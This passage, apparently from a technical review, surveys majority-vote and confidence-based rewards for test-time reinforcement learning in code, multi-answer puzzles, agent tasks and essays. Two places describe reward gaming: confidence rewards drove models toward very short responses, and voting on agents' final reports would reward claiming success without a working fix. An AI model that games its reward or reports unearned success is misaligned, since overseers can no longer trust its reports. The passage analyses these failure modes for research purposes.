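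In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They had the model write the test inputs too, and scored each program by the fraction of inputs on which it gave the most common output.

| Agreement score | Wrong programs, Qwen3-4B | Wrong programs, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
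| 1.0 | 44.2% | 51.9% |
| 0.5 or less | 92.0% | 91.3% |

A perfect score is therefore right only about half the time, while a low score nearly always means the program is wrong. This difference is partly because the problems were hard, since about 74% of the untrained models' programs were wrong. Still, a label that is right 92% of the time is much more useful for training than one that is right 56% of the time.

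Their method, ERPO, therefore learns only from the lower-scoring half of the programs for each problem, mostly by making them less likely. A penalty keeps the model's output from becoming too random. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, where pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs is correct:

| Training signal | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
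| Agreement score, used directly | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Public tests with correct outputs | 33.8% | 35.4% |

ERPO even beat training on the public tests, which are reliable but incomplete. Its gains carried over to three other programming benchmarks. It shares a weakness with SCRL's similar penalties for unpopular answers, because a correct program gets a low score when many others have the same bug. About 8% of the low-scoring programs were correct.

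The methods also need a rule for programs that crash. Launer and colleagues discard any program that crashes on any input, while Xu and colleagues give it no credit for that input. *CoSPlay* (2026) treats the crash as missing evidence, so the program can still join a group if its other outputs match the group's.

*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) groups programs by their syntax trees, without running them, after replacing the names of variables and functions with placeholders. Programs that differ only in these names are grouped together, but two correct algorithms with different structures are separated. The grouping therefore measures whether the model repeatedly writes the same program, which is a less direct sign of correctness than whether its programs do the same thing.

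Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, left out voting because it's hard to define when two programs are equivalent without running them. They tested four rewards based on the model's confidence, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All four gave early gains and then failed. The best reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 training steps, but accuracy later declined. Training with real tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps. Average responses under the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or less, since short responses made the model look more confident.

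Training with real tests improved on an early checkpoint from one confidence-based run but couldn't undo the damage in a late one. It reached 15.1% when started from step 50 but only 12.0% from step 105. The pattern of early gains followed by collapse resembles that of majority voting in mathematics, but these results don't show how voting on program outputs would behave over long training.

### Questions with several correct answers

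Voting relies on correct solutions converging on one answer. If a question has several correct answers, the vote rewards the most common one and treats the rest as errors. Suppose the task is to name a prime number between 10 and 30, and 16 samples give 13 six times, 17 four times, 11 three times, 21 twice and 29 once. TTRL rewards only 13. The primes 17, 11 and 29 receive zero reward, as does 21, which isn't prime. Frequency can't separate the correct answers from the wrong one, because 21 appears more often than 29.

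*MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on puzzles with known sets of valid answers. In one, the model has to propose a three-dimensional structure that fits a given view from above. After TTRL, nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were valid, which would give it near-perfect accuracy, but they covered only 9% of the valid structures.

Rewarding more of the popular answers lowered accuracy on a task about inferring causes, from almost 100% to 19% when the two most frequent answers earned a reward and to 1% when the top three did. This is probably because the second most frequent answer is often wrong once one valid answer dominates. These runs also gave rarer answers larger rewards, which would have amplified such errors.

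MS-TTRL uses frequency only to encourage variety and has the model check correctness separately. The model checks each distinct answer eight times against the conditions of the problem. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. Answers in between earn their pass rate as a reward, and the model checks them again later. If an accepted answer appears $n$ times among $G$ samples, its reward is

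$$0.9 + 0.1\,\frac{G}{n}.$$

In the example, 13 would get 1.17 and 29 would get 2.5, while 21 would get nothing if the checks catch it.

On the structure puzzle, this raised the share of valid answers found by Qwen3-8B from 9% to 57%, compared with 55% for a similar method that uses correct labels. But these puzzles have explicit rules, so checking an answer may be much easier than finding every valid answer. On a mathematics benchmark much like the prime example, the method found 44% of the valid answers and TTRL found 34%, but the untrained model found more than either.

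Mistaken checks could also do lasting damage, because MS-TTRL stores its decisions to accept or reject answers and doesn't revisit them. If it accepts a rare wrong answer, that answer keeps receiving an especially large reward.

Step labels have the same problem. When the target is 13, a valid step that leads only to 29 gets a score of zero. Labeling steps for such questions requires a set of accepted answers as the target, which the vote alone can't provide.

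### Voting on the work of agents

For an agent that edits files, browses websites or uses other tools, the most direct thing to vote on is the final state, such as the contents of a database or code repository. But harmless differences in things like file names and timestamps would prevent exact matches. For a software repair, one could run the repaired programs on the same inputs and group them by output. That would miss side effects outside the program's output, such as a deleted backup.

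Voting on the next action could give feedback during a long task. The samples have to start from the same state, because agents that took different first actions may then be in different states. Even then, the most common action may only reflect the model's habit. If seven of ten samples start by opening a file and three start by searching the repository, both choices may be fine.

The agent's final report is the easiest output to compare and the least reliable. If an agent reports in ten runs that it fixed a bug, the reports agree even if none of the repairs work. Training on such votes would reward the agent for claiming success, whether or not it fixed the bug.

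Jin and colleagues argue that training without complete tests would be especially useful for coding agents, whose tasks are long and rarely come with full test suites. They suggest that internal signals could select promising attempts or score intermediate steps. But their experiments cover only self-contained programming problems, and they describe the existing research on agents as limited. Shared bugs and multiple valid solutions are likely to cause at least as much trouble in longer tasks.

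### Essays, plans and open research

Some tasks have no single answer for the samples to converge on. Two good essays on the same topic may have different theses, and two good travel plans may visit different cities. Grouping whole responses by meaning would put nearly every one in its own group.

One can still look for agreement on parts of a response. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) looks for agreement between segments of several responses and uses it to produce a better one. Farquhar and colleagues break a biography into individual claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. They use questions because regenerating a sentence might produce one version about the person's family and another about their career, which differ in topic but don't disagree about facts. In a test with 150 claims from 21 GPT-4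 biographies, semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

This works because a claim about a birthplace has a right answer, even though the biography as a whole doesn't. Agreement on an essay's thesis or a plan's priorities, by contrast, shows which choices are typical of the model, and a typical choice may be sensible or merely conventional. Rewarding typical choices would make the model's essays and plans more alike without necessarily making them better.

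In open research, the most valuable answer may appear in only a few samples. If 60 of 64 proposals repeat a familiar explanation and one gives a new explanation that is correct, a majority vote selects the familiar one. Determining which explanation is right requires evidence other than the vote count, such as the result of an experiment.

Monte Carlo step labels are also undefined for such tasks, because the continuations have no common answer to reach. A vote could still label the factual claims and calculations in an essay or research proposal, but it would not measure whether they together make a good argument.
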